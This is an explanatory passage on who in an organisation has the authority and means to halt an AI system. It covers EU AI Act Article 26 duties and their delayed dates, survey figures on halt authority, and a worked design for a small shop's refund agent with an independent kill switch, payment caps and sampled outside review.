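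Deployers must tell the provider immediately about serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26*. Six months could be too short for the insurer, whose customers may take that long to win an appeal. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

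This year's amendments delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as certain hiring tools, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the new dates cover deployers as well as providers. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

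Like the threefold division, Article 26 requires organisations to monitor the system, name an overseer and suspend use when necessary. But the duty to suspend falls on the organisation as a whole, and a competent, well-supported overseer may still report to the manager who wants the system to run. A company preparing for 2027 could therefore meet the formal requirements and leave its overseer in the same position as the testers of GPT-4o, who had doubts but could not block the launch.

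### How many organisations let someone stop

The most direct survey figures on who can halt AI projects come from *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm EY. In January and February 2026, EY commissioned an online survey of 500 US business leaders at director level or above in technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Half said their AI governance or ethics leaders have full independent authority to halt important or profitable AI projects that fail the company's safety and ethical rules. Another 42% said the board or the chief executive must intervene or approve the halt.

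The question was about halting projects, which can mean cancelling one before launch, not about who may switch off a running system. Wondrasek (2026), in *Assigning Accountability for Enterprise AI Before Something Goes Wrong*, nevertheless presents the 42% as the share of companies where stopping a production system needs the board or chief executive. The figure for running systems could be lower if on-call engineers can act without asking, or higher if nobody has considered who may stop them. Large American technology companies also do not represent hospitals or insurers well.

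The executives may also have overstated the power of their governance staff. In the same survey, they estimated that 52% of AI initiatives in individual departments run without formal approval or oversight, and even an ethics leader with full authority to halt projects cannot halt one that nobody has reported.

ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, reports in *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) that 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. Knight Capital's faulty trading lasted less than an hour. Some of the respondents who did not know may have colleagues who do.

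The people responsible for an AI system may also lack full control over it. In an IBM survey of 2,000 senior technology executives in early 2026, two-thirds of the chief information officers and chief technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control (CIO Dive, 2026). These executives have some reason to complain about their accountability, so the figure is best read as a sign that the worry is common.

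If a halt required approval from the insurer's chief executive, and reaching them took three hours, a real fault would cost about 500,000 dollars in the meantime. Boards may reasonably want a say over halts that could cost the company a lot of money, and they can have it by hearing appeals after the system has stopped.

### Organisations without a risk department

A company with a dozen employees cannot staff three separate functions, and the rules generally do not require it to. SR 11-7 allowed a model's developers or users to do some of the validation if an independent person critically reviewed their work. Even the European trading regulation lets a third party do the independent monitoring and a firm without a risk department assign the yearly report to another function. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act also simplify some obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU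 AI Act implementation*.

Wondrasek, writing for a software company, proposes a minimal arrangement that a small business could adopt quickly. Each important AI system gets one named business owner, who alone accepts the remaining risk, and a "platform owner", who runs the technology and may stop the system without asking permission. A one-page table lists who decides on approval, launch, changes, stops and risk. A manager can test the arrangement by asking who could stop the company's most important AI system without calling the boss.

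This advice is sensible, though it comes without evidence that companies that follow it do better. It is weakest in small companies, where the platform owner is often the engineer who built the system. Wondrasek warns against letting the person who benefits from a system decide when to halt it. An engineer with a reputation to protect has a milder version of the same conflict, so a second person should also be able to stop the system.

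An online shop with twelve employees might use an AI agent that approves about 100 refunds a day, at 40 dollars each. The engineer watches the logs, and the head of customer service formally accepts the remaining risk. The bookkeeper, who reports to neither of them, is allowed to switch off the agent's access to the shop's payment account. The bookkeeper does not understand the model but can see money leaving the bank, and the engineer does not control that evidence. The bookkeeper acts when refunds cross a written threshold, such as 5,000 dollars by noon.

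At night, a daily cap on the payment account can limit losses. If a fault made the agent approve 500 refunds before morning, the shop would lose 20,000 dollars without a cap, but no more than 6,000 dollars with a cap set at that amount. On a day with many legitimate refunds, some customers would have to wait until the next morning for their money, which is a minor drawback.

The shop can also pay an outsider to read 50 randomly chosen refund decisions each quarter. If the agent gets 5% of all refund decisions wrong, the reviewer has a 92% chance of seeing at least one mistake (1 − 0.95^50). SR 11-7 advised banks that hire outside reviewers to agree on the work in writing and to have an employee who can understand the results and make sure the bank acts on them. At the shop, the head of customer service could take this role.

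Someone who runs a business alone has to hold all three duties. An accountant or a friend in the same trade could set the trigger, since executives in the experiments on failing products were less biased when someone else set the rule than when they wrote it themselves. The owner could also ask the payment provider to delay any increase in the cap by a day, so that nobody can raise it during a bad night. If neither is possible, the agent can recommend refunds and leave the owner to approve them, which takes an hour and forty minutes a day at one minute per refund.
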